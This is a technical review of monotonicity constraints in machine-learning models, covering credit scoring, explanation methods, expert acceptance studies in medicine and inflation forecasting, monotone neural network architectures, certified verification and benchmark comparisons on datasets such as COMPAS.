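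The joint model removes the reward for paying later, but it doesn't always add a penalty. For borrowers without 90-day delays, replacing a 30-day delay with a 60-day one leaves the result unchanged to the one decimal place that Chen and Ye report. An unconstrained additive model had treated 30-day delays as more important than 60-day delays for borrowers with more than one, so the constraint probably removed a difference that was in the wrong direction.

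Pairwise constraints wouldn't help the applicant who bought the car. They can compare two delays because one can replace the other, but there is no obvious way to convert a thousand dollars of income into percentage points of credit use.

### Neural additive models

Chen and Ye built on neural additive models, which train a small neural network for each input and add up the results. A person can plot each network as a single curve and check it for anything odd. In their 2022 paper, they added penalties for violating individual and weak pairwise monotonicity, and increased the penalties until the violations disappeared.

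| Model | AUC, Taiwan Credit | AUC, Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Neural additive model | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Monotonic neural additive model | 79.2% | 80.0% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The ordinary network had only two hidden units, so matching it doesn't show that additive models can perform as well as a large network or the boosted trees in Koklev's benchmark. Each dataset also had only one random split, which makes a lead of 0.3 points weak evidence, though the gain over logistic regression on the Taiwanese data is much larger.

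The Taiwanese data also show how a constraint can correct a misleading pattern. The default rate rises as the most recent payment goes from zero to three months late, then falls at four months. Chen and Ye suggest that collection agencies may have pressed the most overdue borrowers to pay, or that people with bad records are missing from the sample because they couldn't get credit. The unconstrained additive model learned a curve that falls after two months.

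The monotonic version is almost flat for delays longer than two months. Chen and Ye say this is still wrong, since a longer delay should mean more risk. They leave the lender to decide whether this matters, because a two-month delay may already be enough to refuse credit.

Their method has weaknesses that a validator should know about. It checks slopes only at evenly spaced points, so it could miss a narrow dip between two of them. The training procedure, as printed in both papers, also stops as soon as any one of the penalties reaches zero, when it should continue until all of them do. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies it could end up with a model that violates some of the constraints. Late payments are counted in whole numbers, so a validator can check every combination and leave no gaps between points. With up to two delays of each kind, there are only 27 combinations.

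### Do explanation methods respect the constraints?

In an additive model, the points for each input already explain the score. Chen and Ye's joint function and boosted trees don't separate this way, so a lender needs a way to divide the score among the inputs. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) examines two common methods. Both start from a baseline, such as a borrower with no late payments, and divide the difference between the baseline's output and the applicant's among the inputs.

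The baseline Shapley method replaces the baseline's inputs with the applicant's one at a time, in every order, and averages the change each replacement causes. The integrated gradients method changes all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, and adds up each one's contribution along the way. For an additive model, the two methods give the same answer.

Shapley values can violate pairwise monotonicity. In Chen's example, risk is log(1 + 10a + 9b), where a counts serious delays and b counts milder ones. The model obeys the strong pairwise constraint because a serious delay always adds more risk than a mild one. For a borrower with four serious delays and one mild one, the Shapley values are about 2.7 and 1.3, or about 0.7 for each serious delay and 1.3 for the mild one. The mild delay gets so much credit because Shapley values average over the orders in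 which the features can be added, and in half of those orders the mild delay comes first, when the curve is steepest. Integrated gradients give 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.8 for each serious delay and 0.7 for the mild one, so a serious delay correctly gets more credit.

Chen warns that the Shapley result could lead customers to believe that longer delays matter less. A refusal notice that ranked the inputs by their total contributions would still put serious delays first under either method. The explanation becomes misleading if the lender or the customer divides those totals by the number of delays.

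Integrated gradients have a different flaw. An input's contribution can fall even when raising that input raises the model's output. For example, if the output is ab / (a + b) and the baseline is zero for both inputs, raising a from 1 to 3 while b stays at 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the contribution of a from 0.25 to about 0.19. The Shapley value of a rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Chen proves that Shapley values never fall in this situation if the model is monotone. For integrated gradients, he suggests using the applicant's previous record as the baseline, so that an input that rises never gets a negative contribution.

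Explanations that look reasonable are poor evidence that a model is monotone. Chen trained an unconstrained network on *Give Me Some Credit* and added one 30-day delay to a borrower's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, yet the Shapley value for 30-day delays rose. The integrated gradients contribution fell, but that doesn't prove a violation because it can also happen in a monotone model.

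Integrated gradients did expose another fault in the same network. They gave each 90-day delay a smaller average contribution than a 60-day delay, which Chen proves cannot happen if the model obeys strong pairwise monotonicity. Shapley values showed a similar pattern, but that pattern doesn't prove a violation, because Shapley values can also produce it for models that obey the constraint, as they did in Chen and Ye's constrained model for a borrower with two 90-day delays and one 60-day delay.

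Integrated gradients need a model whose output changes smoothly, so they don't work with ordinary boosted trees. Even with a neural network, they rely on the model's output at impossible values, such as one and a half late payments. Chen concludes that neither method meets every requirement, and calls for a version of Shapley values that respects strong pairwise monotonicity.

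## Whether domain experts accept constrained models

Claims that specialists and regulators prefer monotone models usually rest on experience or common sense, and few researchers have tested them. The most direct test is *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001), in which a program learned rules for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability, with and without monotonicity constraints. Medical experts then said how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones, and on average the experts were more willing to use them.

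The same researchers had described a first dementia test in detail four years earlier (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, 1997). The figures below come from that paper.

### Two neurologists and 32 lists of rules

The data came from a US Alzheimer's registry and included patients' answers to two standard dementia questionnaires and their age, sex and education. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold, but the program learned short lists of rules instead. One list, learned without constraints, classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street, though neurologists would count both of these errors as signs of impairment.

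The program imposes the constraints by discarding every condition that contradicts them. For example, a rule for "normal" may require fewer than two mistakes in recalling an address, but not more than two. This makes the whole list monotone, whatever the order of the rules. If a patient makes more errors, no new rule for "normal" can start to apply and no rule for "impaired" can stop applying, so a patient already classified as impaired stays impaired.

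Over 50 random splits of the data, with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing, the constrained lists were right for 90.7% of patients and the unconstrained ones for 90.6%. Reversing all the constraints lowered accuracy to 88.1%. An unconstrained list had 4.65 conditions on average, and nearly half of them (2.13) were counterintuitive because they went against the expected direction. Excluding such conditions did not lower accuracy.

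Pazzani and colleagues say this is partly because several conditions often separate the patients about equally well. They cite an earlier experiment in which more than 25,000 different decision trees were consistent with the same 20 training examples. With so many candidates, there is a good chance that one of the accurate ones also agrees with what doctors expect.

To test acceptance, the researchers trained 16 lists of each kind on random subsets of 200 patients. Two neurologists rated each of the 32 lists from 0 to 10 for how willing they would be to follow it in screening.

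| | Average rating, no constraints | Average rating, constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist working on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Independent neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Chance differences between the lists are very unlikely to explain either gap (p < 0.001 for both). But two people can't represent neurologists in general, and one of them knew that the project aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The independent neurologist's ratings are more informative. This doctor also preferred the constrained rules, but their rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal.

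The neurologists' ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions than with the total number of conditions. The strength of the correlation was 0.43 versus 0.21 for the first neurologist and 0.62 versus 0.02 for the second.

Nobody in the experiment screened a patient, and stated willingness to use a rule is weak evidence about what doctors would do. A neurologist who gives a rule 6 out of 10 on paper may ignore it with a patient in the room. A higher rating also doesn't mean better diagnoses. The two kinds of list were equally accurate, so the constraints could improve care only by getting doctors to use a rule they would otherwise ignore. That could still be valuable, because the team had previously found that learned models screened for early dementia better than the average practitioner.

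### Six clinicians and a survival model

Direct comparisons are still rare. In the most substantial recent one, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 US prostate cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Five clinicians answered a survey on how an increase in each input affects survival if the others stay the same. The team then met with a senior clinician to discuss the inputs on which a majority agreed. They constrained nine of these, including age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, so that predicted survival could never rise when any of the nine increased.

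Gradient-boosted trees trained on 68,345 patients had an AUC of 0.77 both with and without the constraints, but their curves looked quite different. The unconstrained model's average predictions rose and fell as tumour stage and PSA increased, even in ranges with plenty of patients.

Six clinicians then compared the two versions on 216 patients, 36 each. For every patient, a clinician saw two bar charts showing the five inputs that mattered most to each model, measured by Shapley values, and chose the better prediction. The clinicians knew the study was about aligning AI with clinical experience, but not how the models differed. Vallon and colleagues found that the difference between the models became more apparent to clinicians the more the two explanations differed.

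This result is modest. The team deliberately picked pairs of models whose explanations differed a lot, so the difference would be harder to see in a typical pair. The clinicians also judged charts rather than outcomes. The two models ranked patients equally well overall, so preferring the constrained one wouldn't mean a clinician had spotted the better predictor. And as Chen's credit examples showed, Shapley values can look wrong for a model that obeys its constraints and right for one that doesn't.

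Broader research on trust in prediction models doesn't settle whether domain experts accept constrained models. *Trust in Prediction Models* (Ooge and Verbert, 2021) reports a pilot study with four people experienced in predictive modelling. The study found that domain expertise alone could not fully predict how much someone trusted a model, and that trust is hard to measure accurately.

### Splitting inflation into demand and supply

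Central banks have to explain their forecasts to the public. The right response to inflation also depends on its cause, since strong demand and a supply shock call for different policies. A Bank of England staff working paper by Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, describes two ways to build such explanations into a model.

One is a block-additive model. The economist sorts the inputs into p groups, such as labour market data or energy prices, and the model learns a separate function for each group:

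F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

where x₁ is the first group of inputs, x₂ the second, and so on. Inputs can interact within a group but not across groups, so every forecast splits exactly into one contribution per group. The other is a set of monotonicity constraints whose directions come from economic theory.

Their main example combines the two in a model of UK inflation. It has five blocks of boosted trees: a trend, domestic and global demand, and domestic and global supply. Some inputs, such as the unemployment gap (how far unemployment is from its normal level), appear in both demand and supply blocks with opposite constraints. Lower unemployment can never reduce predicted inflation in the demand block, because a busy economy pushes prices up, and can never increase it in the supply block.

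The constrained model forecast inflation about as well as a random forest and an unconstrained boosted model. In its estimates, the recent surge in inflation came from strong supply effects, a positive contribution from demand and a rising trend, and demand pulled inflation down during the global financial crisis. Without the constraints, the demand contribution no longer followed a plausible cycle, and the model understated the role of supply.

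Good forecasts don't confirm this split, however. Suppose unemployment falls by one point and predicted inflation rises by 0.3 points. The model could attribute +0.4 to demand and −0.1 to supply, or +0.9 and −0.6. Both versions satisfy the constraints and give the same forecast. The same is true if any increasing function of unemployment is added to the supply block and subtracted from the demand block. Training settles on one split, but inflation data can't show that it is the right one. Buckmann and Potjagailo acknowledge that the model is predictive and doesn't fully identify the economic causes.

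The opposite constraints also allow the total forecast to rise or fall as unemployment rises. They determine how the forecast is explained, but unlike the constraints in a credit model, they don't guarantee to an auditor which way the forecast will move when unemployment changes.

Policy economists have a statistical reason to want constraints too. Macroeconomic series are short and their variables move together, so a flexible model easily learns accidental patterns. Buckmann and Potjagailo argue that a model whose outputs contradict expert knowledge is unlikely to gain acceptance, but they don't test this on policymakers.

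### Why expert advice helps most with little data

Suppose 80% of patients with an early-stage tumour survive for ten years, compared with 70% of those with a late-stage tumour. In a sample of 20 patients from each group, the late-stage patients will do better about 18% of the time by chance. With 200 patients per group, this happens about 1% of the time, and with 2,000 it almost never happens.

Suppose the true rates are 80% for early-stage patients and 70% for late-stage ones, but a small sample shows the reverse. An unconstrained model reproduces the reversed rates and is off by ten points for each group. The constrained model that best fits the same data predicts 75% for both groups and is off by five. In a large sample the order is already right, so the constraint doesn't change the predictions.

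Vallon and colleagues trained constrained and unconstrained versions of a model on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constrained version did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two were about equal with 300 or more patients. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich report in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2005) that constrained probabilistic models often did better on new cases than unconstrained ones.

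Experts' advice may be right in general but have exceptions. Shipping prices usually rise with distance, but a trucker might charge less for a long trip that ends near home. Kokel, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Intensive Gradient Boosting*, therefore treat advice as a soft constraint. When a tree splits on an input that should raise the output, but the average on the low side exceeds the average on the high side by ζ, the program lowers each value on the low side by λζ / (2n) and raises each value on the high side by λζ / (2m). Here n and m are the numbers of training cases on the low and high sides, and λ is the weight given to the advice.

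For example, suppose the low side averages 0.6 over four cases, the high side averages 0.2 over 40 cases, and λ = 4. The gap ζ is 0.4, so the low side's average drops to 0.4 and the high side's rises to 0.22. With 400 cases on the low side, its average would have dropped by only 0.002. Advice therefore has more influence where there are fewer cases. As with other soft constraints, violations can remain, and in this example the low side's average is still higher than the high side's.

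Kokel and colleagues report significant improvements over ordinary boosting on 10 of 15 standard datasets. They also tested two less common datasets, on shipping prices and home equity loans. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary boosting | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Ljubljana) | Accuracy | 62.1% | 69.6% |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | Accuracy | 67.7% | 73.7% |
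| Repayment of home equity credit | Accuracy | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Fuel economy of cars | Squared error | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Truck shipping prices | Squared error | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| House prices in Boston | Squared error | 21.5 | 24.1 |

The largest gains in accuracy are on small medical datasets. This fits the theory, but the small size of the datasets makes the gains uncertain. The breast cancer data cover 286 patients, and a fifth of them formed the test set, so a gain of 7.5 points means about four more patients classified correctly. Kokel and colleagues conclude that their method is never worse than learning from data alone, but its error on Boston house prices was 12% higher.

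Many of the monotonicity directions for the standard datasets came from earlier papers. Specialists at a logistics company supplied the directions for the shipping data, which covered 859 trips, and FICO published those for the home equity loan data. On the loan data, the model given these directions did better than the one without them when training samples were small, and it remained better as the samples grew.

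### Unearned trust and hidden discoveries

If experts like models that confirm their beliefs, they may trust a poor model because its curves look right. Pazzani and Bay's *The Independent Sign Bias* (1999) provides evidence of this, although its subjects were students. The paper fits linear equations that predict baseball players' salaries from their statistics. Ordinary regression gave negative weights to batting average, doubles and triples, so the equation predicted a lower salary for a player with more doubles and otherwise identical statistics.

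The sign of a weight in a linear equation fixes the direction of the effect, so constraining the signs makes the equation monotone. Forty-seven undergraduates who knew baseball rated how willing they would be to use equations from five methods for a rough salary estimate, on a scale from −3 to +3. The errors below are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors.

| Method | Average rating | Typical error on new players |
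|---|---|---|
| Average of eight one-variable equations | 0.85 | $983,000 |
| Regression with constrained signs | 0.60 | $925,000 |
| The same, with fewer variables | −0.11 | $913,000 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.82 | $935,000 |
| The same, with fewer variables | −1.09 | $915,000 |

The students rated the least accurate method highest. Its lead over regression with constrained signs was within the margin of error, so the students may have seen no difference between the two. On data about car mileage, though, the top-rated method's squared error was about three times that of any other method. Pazzani and Bay suspect that people notice the signs of the weights and perhaps their rough size, but can't tell which of two similar equations fits better.

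The neurologists' ratings can't rule out the same problem among experts, because the two kinds of rule list they saw were equally accurate. A proper test would vary a model's accuracy separately from its agreement with expectations and check which one experts' trust depends on. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) took a related approach to explanations, asking doctors and laypeople whether to recommend or reject image classifiers. Because the classifiers were hypothetical, the researchers could control how faithful each explanation was to the model and how well it matched domain knowledge. Researchers still need to run this kind of experiment on monotonicity constraints.

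In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, a usability study of software that helps set mechanical ventilators, physicians unanimously rejected explanations in the form of rules. Two of them wrote that these might give "false security". One objection, that the rules only approximated the system, doesn't apply to a hard monotonicity constraint, because the model itself satisfies it. But a doctor who sees that every curve rises or falls as expected could still wrongly assume that the sizes of the effects are right too.

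Constraints can also hide signs of bad data. For example, a hospital might record a missing PSA test as zero, and its doctors might often skip the test for patients who are already very ill. An unconstrained model would predict strangely poor survival at a PSA of zero, which might lead someone to find the recording error. A constrained model would flatten the curve there, hiding the anomaly and leaving the bad data in place.

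A monotonicity constraint can also hide a discovery by flattening a relationship that runs opposite to the expected direction. Pazzani and colleagues recognized in 1997 that violations might lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them. They planned a softer version of their program that would keep a condition that contradicted the expected direction if no other condition was informative enough.

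The usual reply is that developers can train an unconstrained model and examine its violations before imposing constraints. Vallon and colleagues did part of this when they plotted the unconstrained curves above the number of patients at each value. Developers can also check whether a dip reappears in other samples and other kinds of model. On the prostate data, a neural network and boosted trees produced very different curves for tumour stage, which is a reason to doubt the details of both. If a dip persists and including it improves predictions for new patients, clinicians can look for a cause. Having clinicians commit to a direction beforehand, as in the survey, helps because people can often think of a reason for a pattern once they have seen it.

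This reply works best with large datasets, where a correct constraint adds little accuracy. With 20 patients per group, a real reversal looks much like a chance one, so the developer has to rely on the experts' judgment in the cases where the constraint most influences the predictions.

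## Neural networks tested on COMPAS and other public datasets

The prostate study and Koklev's credit benchmark constrained boosted trees, where a program can check every split. A neural network has no splits, so researchers have had to find other ways to keep its output from falling as an input rises. They usually compare their methods on public datasets, including four that *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* used in 2020.

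| Dataset | What the model predicts | Inputs (constrained) | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends within two years | 13 (4) | 4,937 | 1,235 |
| Loan Defaulter | Whether a borrower defaults | 28 (5) | 418,697 | 70,212 |
| Blog Feedback | Comments on a blog post in the next 24 hours | 276 (8) | 47,302 | 6,968 |
| Chest X-ray | Whether a patient has a chest disease | An image and 4 others (2) | 4,484 | 1,122 |

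The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score that US courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with an investigation that found the score biased against Black defendants. The benchmark models use these records to predict reoffending, not to reproduce the commercial score. Their predicted risk must never fall as the number of adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours or other convictions rises.

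Loan Defaulter consists of Lending Club loans. Its constraints are the three that Koklev used, plus constraints on bankruptcies and length of employment, but the results aren't comparable with his. Only 20% of his borrowers defaulted, so a model that always predicted repayment would be right 80% of the time. The best accuracy on Loan Defaulter is about 65%, so this version probably contains a much larger share of defaults. In Chest X-ray, the predicted risk must not fall as age or the number of follow-up examinations increases, and the image is unconstrained.

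### Non-negative weights

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. As in Airbnb's squared-weight network, the network is monotone if no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases. Unconstrained inputs can have weights of either sign in the first layer.

This method is about 30 years old, and it works badly with the most common modern activation function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With one input x and one layer of hidden units, the network computes

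f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙx + bₙ),

where no a or w is negative. Each term is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line. As x increases, terms switch on and never switch off again, so the slope of f can only grow. The curve is therefore convex, which means it can rise faster and faster but never level off.

Suppose the best risk score is 30 for a defendant with no prior convictions, 50 for one with two and 60 for one with four. A convex curve that gives 30 at zero and 60 at four can't exceed 45 at two, because it can't go above the straight line between those points. Adding units doesn't help, and neither does adding layers, because feeding one increasing convex function into another gives a function that is also increasing and convex. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) demonstrates this with the function x³ between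 −1 and 1, which levels off before zero and steepens after it. Going from 2 hidden units to 32 brought no significant improvement.

If the unconstrained inputs enter the same network, the output is convex in them too. Predicted risk could then dip in the middle of the age range but not peak there.

Older networks avoided the problem with S-shaped activation functions, such as Airbnb's tanh units. These flatten at both ends, so the curve can level off. But training follows slopes, and a unit's slope is almost zero where it flattens, so training can stall.

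### Letting the curve level off

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the non-negative weights and use three activation functions in each layer. Some units use ReLU. Others use its reflection, min(0, u), which rises until zero and is flat afterwards. The rest use a function that rises from −1 to 1 and is flat on both sides. None of the three ever falls, so the guarantee still holds. The first two are already enough for a good approximation of x³. The function

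0.25x + 1.5 min(0, x + 0.5) + 1.5 max(0, x − 0.5)

equals x³ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A single layer needs the third function to produce an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. ReLU units keep sloping to the right-hand end, and reflected units slope from the left-hand end, so no sum of the two has this shape.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that networks with several layers do not need the third function. Feeding a reflected unit into a ReLU unit gives max(0, min(0, u) + 1), which is 0 when u is at most −1, rises to 1 at u = 0 and stays at 1 for larger u. They prove that four layers alternating ReLU and its reflection can approximate any monotone function, however many inputs it has. Runje and Shankaranarayana's proof allowed for up to as many layers as the function has inputs.

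Plain ReLU units also suffice if no weight is positive and the number of layers is even. Each layer reverses the direction of a change, so two layers restore it, but the reversal turns the ReLUs in every second layer into their reflections. The hidden units with direction −1 in FICO's networks would have the same effect if those networks used ReLU.

Sartor and colleagues recommend a design in which weights can have either sign, and the sign selects the activation function. A weight of 2 contributes 2 max(0, x), and a weight of −2 contributes −2 max(0, −x), which equals 2 min(0, x). Neither contribution decreases as x increases, so training can adjust the weights freely.

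Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, put a learned curve on every connection instead of a single weight. The curve never falls if its coefficients are in increasing order. The network learns the first coefficient and the logarithm of each increase from one coefficient to the next, so every increase is positive whatever values it learns. An analyst can plot the curve on any connection, but after the first layer the curves describe mixtures of inputs, so they are as hard to interpret as the middle layers of a deep lattice network.

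### Penalties during training

Soft constraints don't change the network's design. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* adds a penalty for each training case at which the output slopes the wrong way. In a test on the Adult data that varied each person's education over its full range, predicted income never fell as education rose for 85.6% of people. A deep lattice network had no violations and a slightly higher AUC (0.917 against 0.908), but took about 16 times as long to train. In a second test, on whether airline passengers buy extras, the penalty method scored 98.5% on the same monotonicity measure and had a higher AUC than the lattice network (0.722 against 0.708).

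Violations can survive because the penalty applies only at the training cases, so the network's output can still fall between them. The formula may also contribute, because it adds up the slopes for all the constrained inputs before checking the sign. If the output rises by 0.5 per unit of education and falls by 0.3 per unit of working hours, the sum is positive and the penalty is zero. The airline data had only one constrained input, so slopes couldn't cancel there.

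*DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) fits a straight line to the network's predictions and penalizes the network where its predictions rise by less than the line. The line gives the penalty a clear reference, but the method also penalizes a curve that rises and then levels off, even though such a curve is monotone.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* uses a solver to find pairs of cases that violate monotonicity, and adds corrected versions to the training data. This reduced violations but did not eliminate them, so the method also corrects the model's outputs at prediction time. This second step guarantees monotonicity, but Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) point out in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* that it requires running the solver for every prediction and slows down sharply as the model grows.

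Plots can miss the remaining violations. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* gives an example from COMPAS, using a network trained with a penalty. In the plots for one defendant, the predicted risk never fell as any one of the four constrained counts rose. Yet the network gave a higher risk to an otherwise identical record with lower counts. Each plot changes one count and keeps the rest of the defendant's record fixed, so it can't show a dip that appears only when several counts change.

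### Raising the penalty until a proof succeeds

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* combines a penalty with a proof in a loop:

1. Train the network with a penalty of weight λ, starting at 1. At each training step, draw 1,024 random points from the whole range of possible inputs and penalize wrong-way slopes there.
2. Find the network's lowest slope in any constrained input, over the whole range.
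3. If that slope is zero or more, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by ten and train again.

The second step provides the proof. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the slope in a given input is

a₁w₁z₁ + … + aₙwₙzₙ,

where z is 1 for a unit that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. The program has to find the pattern of ones and zeros with the lowest sum, counting only patterns that some possible input produces.

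For x between 0 and 1, the network f(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) has a slope of 3 up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so it passes. The slope would fall to −2 if the second unit could be on alone, but that unit is on only when x is above 0.5, where the first unit is on too. A rule that forbids negative weights would have rejected this network. In one of the certified networks, 43% of the paths from the constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights alone could not have established that it was monotone.

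This kind of search is a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a sum when some variables must be whole numbers and linear inequalities connect them. Here the inequalities tie each z to the input. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ on-off patterns, but the solver can discard a large group of them at once if a lower bound on their slopes is at least zero. It can also stop once it proves that the lowest slope overall is at least zero, without finding its exact value. With 100 units, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. According to the paper, an exact solution is impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables, which fits Wurm's result that the problem is co-NP-complete.

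The number of variables multiplies from layer to layer in deeper networks, so the method splits the network into two-layer blocks and requires each block to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, since two blocks that both reverse the direction would also make a monotone network.

The lowest slope tended to end up slightly below zero, so the paper adds a small margin to the penalty. As printed, the margin makes the penalty ignore slightly negative slopes. This is presumably a misprint, so anyone implementing the penalty would need to check the formula.

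### Do the methods differ by more than chance?

The table combines results from Sartor and colleagues and from Krasnov and colleagues, some of which were copied from earlier papers. The figures after ± are spreads across training runs. For Blog Feedback, lower values are better.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Loan Defaulter accuracy | Blog Feedback error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with constraints | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 63.7 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 | Sartor and colleagues |
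| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped units | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Certified network | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.159 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Three activation functions | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
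| Lipschitz network | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Sign selects the activation function | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | Sartor and colleagues |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.41 ± 0.03% | 0.192 ± 0.002 | Krasnov and colleagues |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 69.6 ± 0.00% | 65.49 ± 0.00% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | Krasnov and colleagues |

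The leading methods are too close to rank on COMPAS. The certified network and the Kolmogorov-Arnold network differ by 0.8 percentage points, or about 10 of the 1,235 test defendants. Chance would typically produce a gap of about that size between two equally good models that disagreed on a tenth of the defendants. The spreads in the table are much smaller because they mainly reflect random variation between training runs, and a different set of defendants could change the order.

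Loan Defaulter's test set is large enough to detect small differences. The min-max network and the Kolmogorov-Arnold network differ by 0.6 points, or about 400 borrowers, which is more than chance would plausibly produce, but the best three or four methods are again indistinguishable. The boosted trees trail by more than a point. Their figures date from the 2020 paper, so weak tuning may be part of the reason.

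The clearest improvement is on Blog Feedback, where Sartor and colleagues reduced the error from 0.154 to 0.149 using settings that Runje and Shankaranarayana had chosen for their own method. Runje and Shankaranarayana reported only the best five of ten runs for each model, which should have favoured their method, so the gain is small but probably real.

Other design choices can matter more than the type of constraint. Nolte and colleagues lowered their Blog Feedback error from 0.160 to 0.155 by keeping only a few important inputs. A "mini" version of the smooth min-max network had an error of 0.154, against 0.192 for the full one. The 2020 paper reported 67.3% on COMPAS for non-negative weights, apparently with ReLU units, and Sartor and colleagues got 69.3% with S-shaped ones. With S-shaped units, this old method matches most of its successors. But Tang and colleagues found that a basic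 network with positive weights did poorly on most of their six datasets, including these three, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the details.

COMPAS may be too easy to fit. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% with a network of 37 parameters, while the certified network had 23,112. If a network that small can predict reoffending almost as well as the inputs allow, a more flexible monotone network has little room to improve.

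Sartor and colleagues didn't use the Chest X-ray dataset. The other results depend on whether the researchers kept a pretrained image network fixed or trained it with the rest of the model.

| Method | Image network fixed | Image network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Certified network | 62.3 ± 0.2% | 66.3 ± 1.0% |
| Lipschitz network | 67.6 ± 0.6% | 70.0 ± 1.4% |
| Smooth min-max network | 67.9 ± 0.4% | 70.1 ± 1.2% |
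| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 67.7 ± 0.02% | 68.7 ± 0.01% |

With a fixed image network, the certified network scores more than five points below the others, a difference of about 60 of the 1,122 test images, too many to attribute to chance. The differences among the other three are within the noise. The spreads for the Kolmogorov-Arnold network are hard to believe, since a single image changes the score by 0.09 points. They may be fractions rather than percentages, in which case 0.02 would mean two points. Krasnov and colleagues warn against reading their small spreads as tight confidence intervals.

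None of the benchmark tables includes an unconstrained neural network, so they can't show how much the constraints reduce accuracy. Krasnov and colleagues did test one on artificial monotone functions, but its errors were so large that the comparison is of little use. With six inputs, its median squared error was 16,063 on a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25.

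### Ethical rules as constraints

Wang and Gupta propose using monotonicity constraints to write ethical rules into a model. Their paper's title refers to deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a rule rather than by its consequences. One such rule is "Do not penalize good attributes." In a model that scores students for scholarships, this rule requires that a higher grade never lower a student's score. Another rule, "Favour the less fortunate", requires that a lower family income never lower the score if everything else is the same.

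An auditor can verify a rule in this form. The rule protects each individual, so nobody can lose a scholarship because of a better grade. Most research on fair machine learning compares groups instead, for example by checking whether a model approves men and women at the same rate. A model can meet one standard without meeting the other, as Wang and Gupta's example of Simpson's paradox shows.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, applied monotonicity constraints to COMPAS. They used records of 7,214 defendants, 45% of whom reoffended within two years, and left out race, sex and the commercial score. Predicted risk had to rise with the number of juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and adult charges, and with the seriousness of the current charge. A pairwise constraint also required a felony to count for at least as much as a misdemeanour.

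Their study includes the unconstrained network that the benchmark tables lack.

| Model | Wrong predictions (of 1,803) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 607 | 71.5% |
| Neural additive model | 613 | 71.5% |
| Monotonic neural additive model | 602 | 71.7% |

The constraints did not detectably reduce performance, although the evidence comes from only one random split and networks with only two hidden units. They did change what the additive model learned. Without them, it gave juvenile misdemeanours much more weight than felonies.

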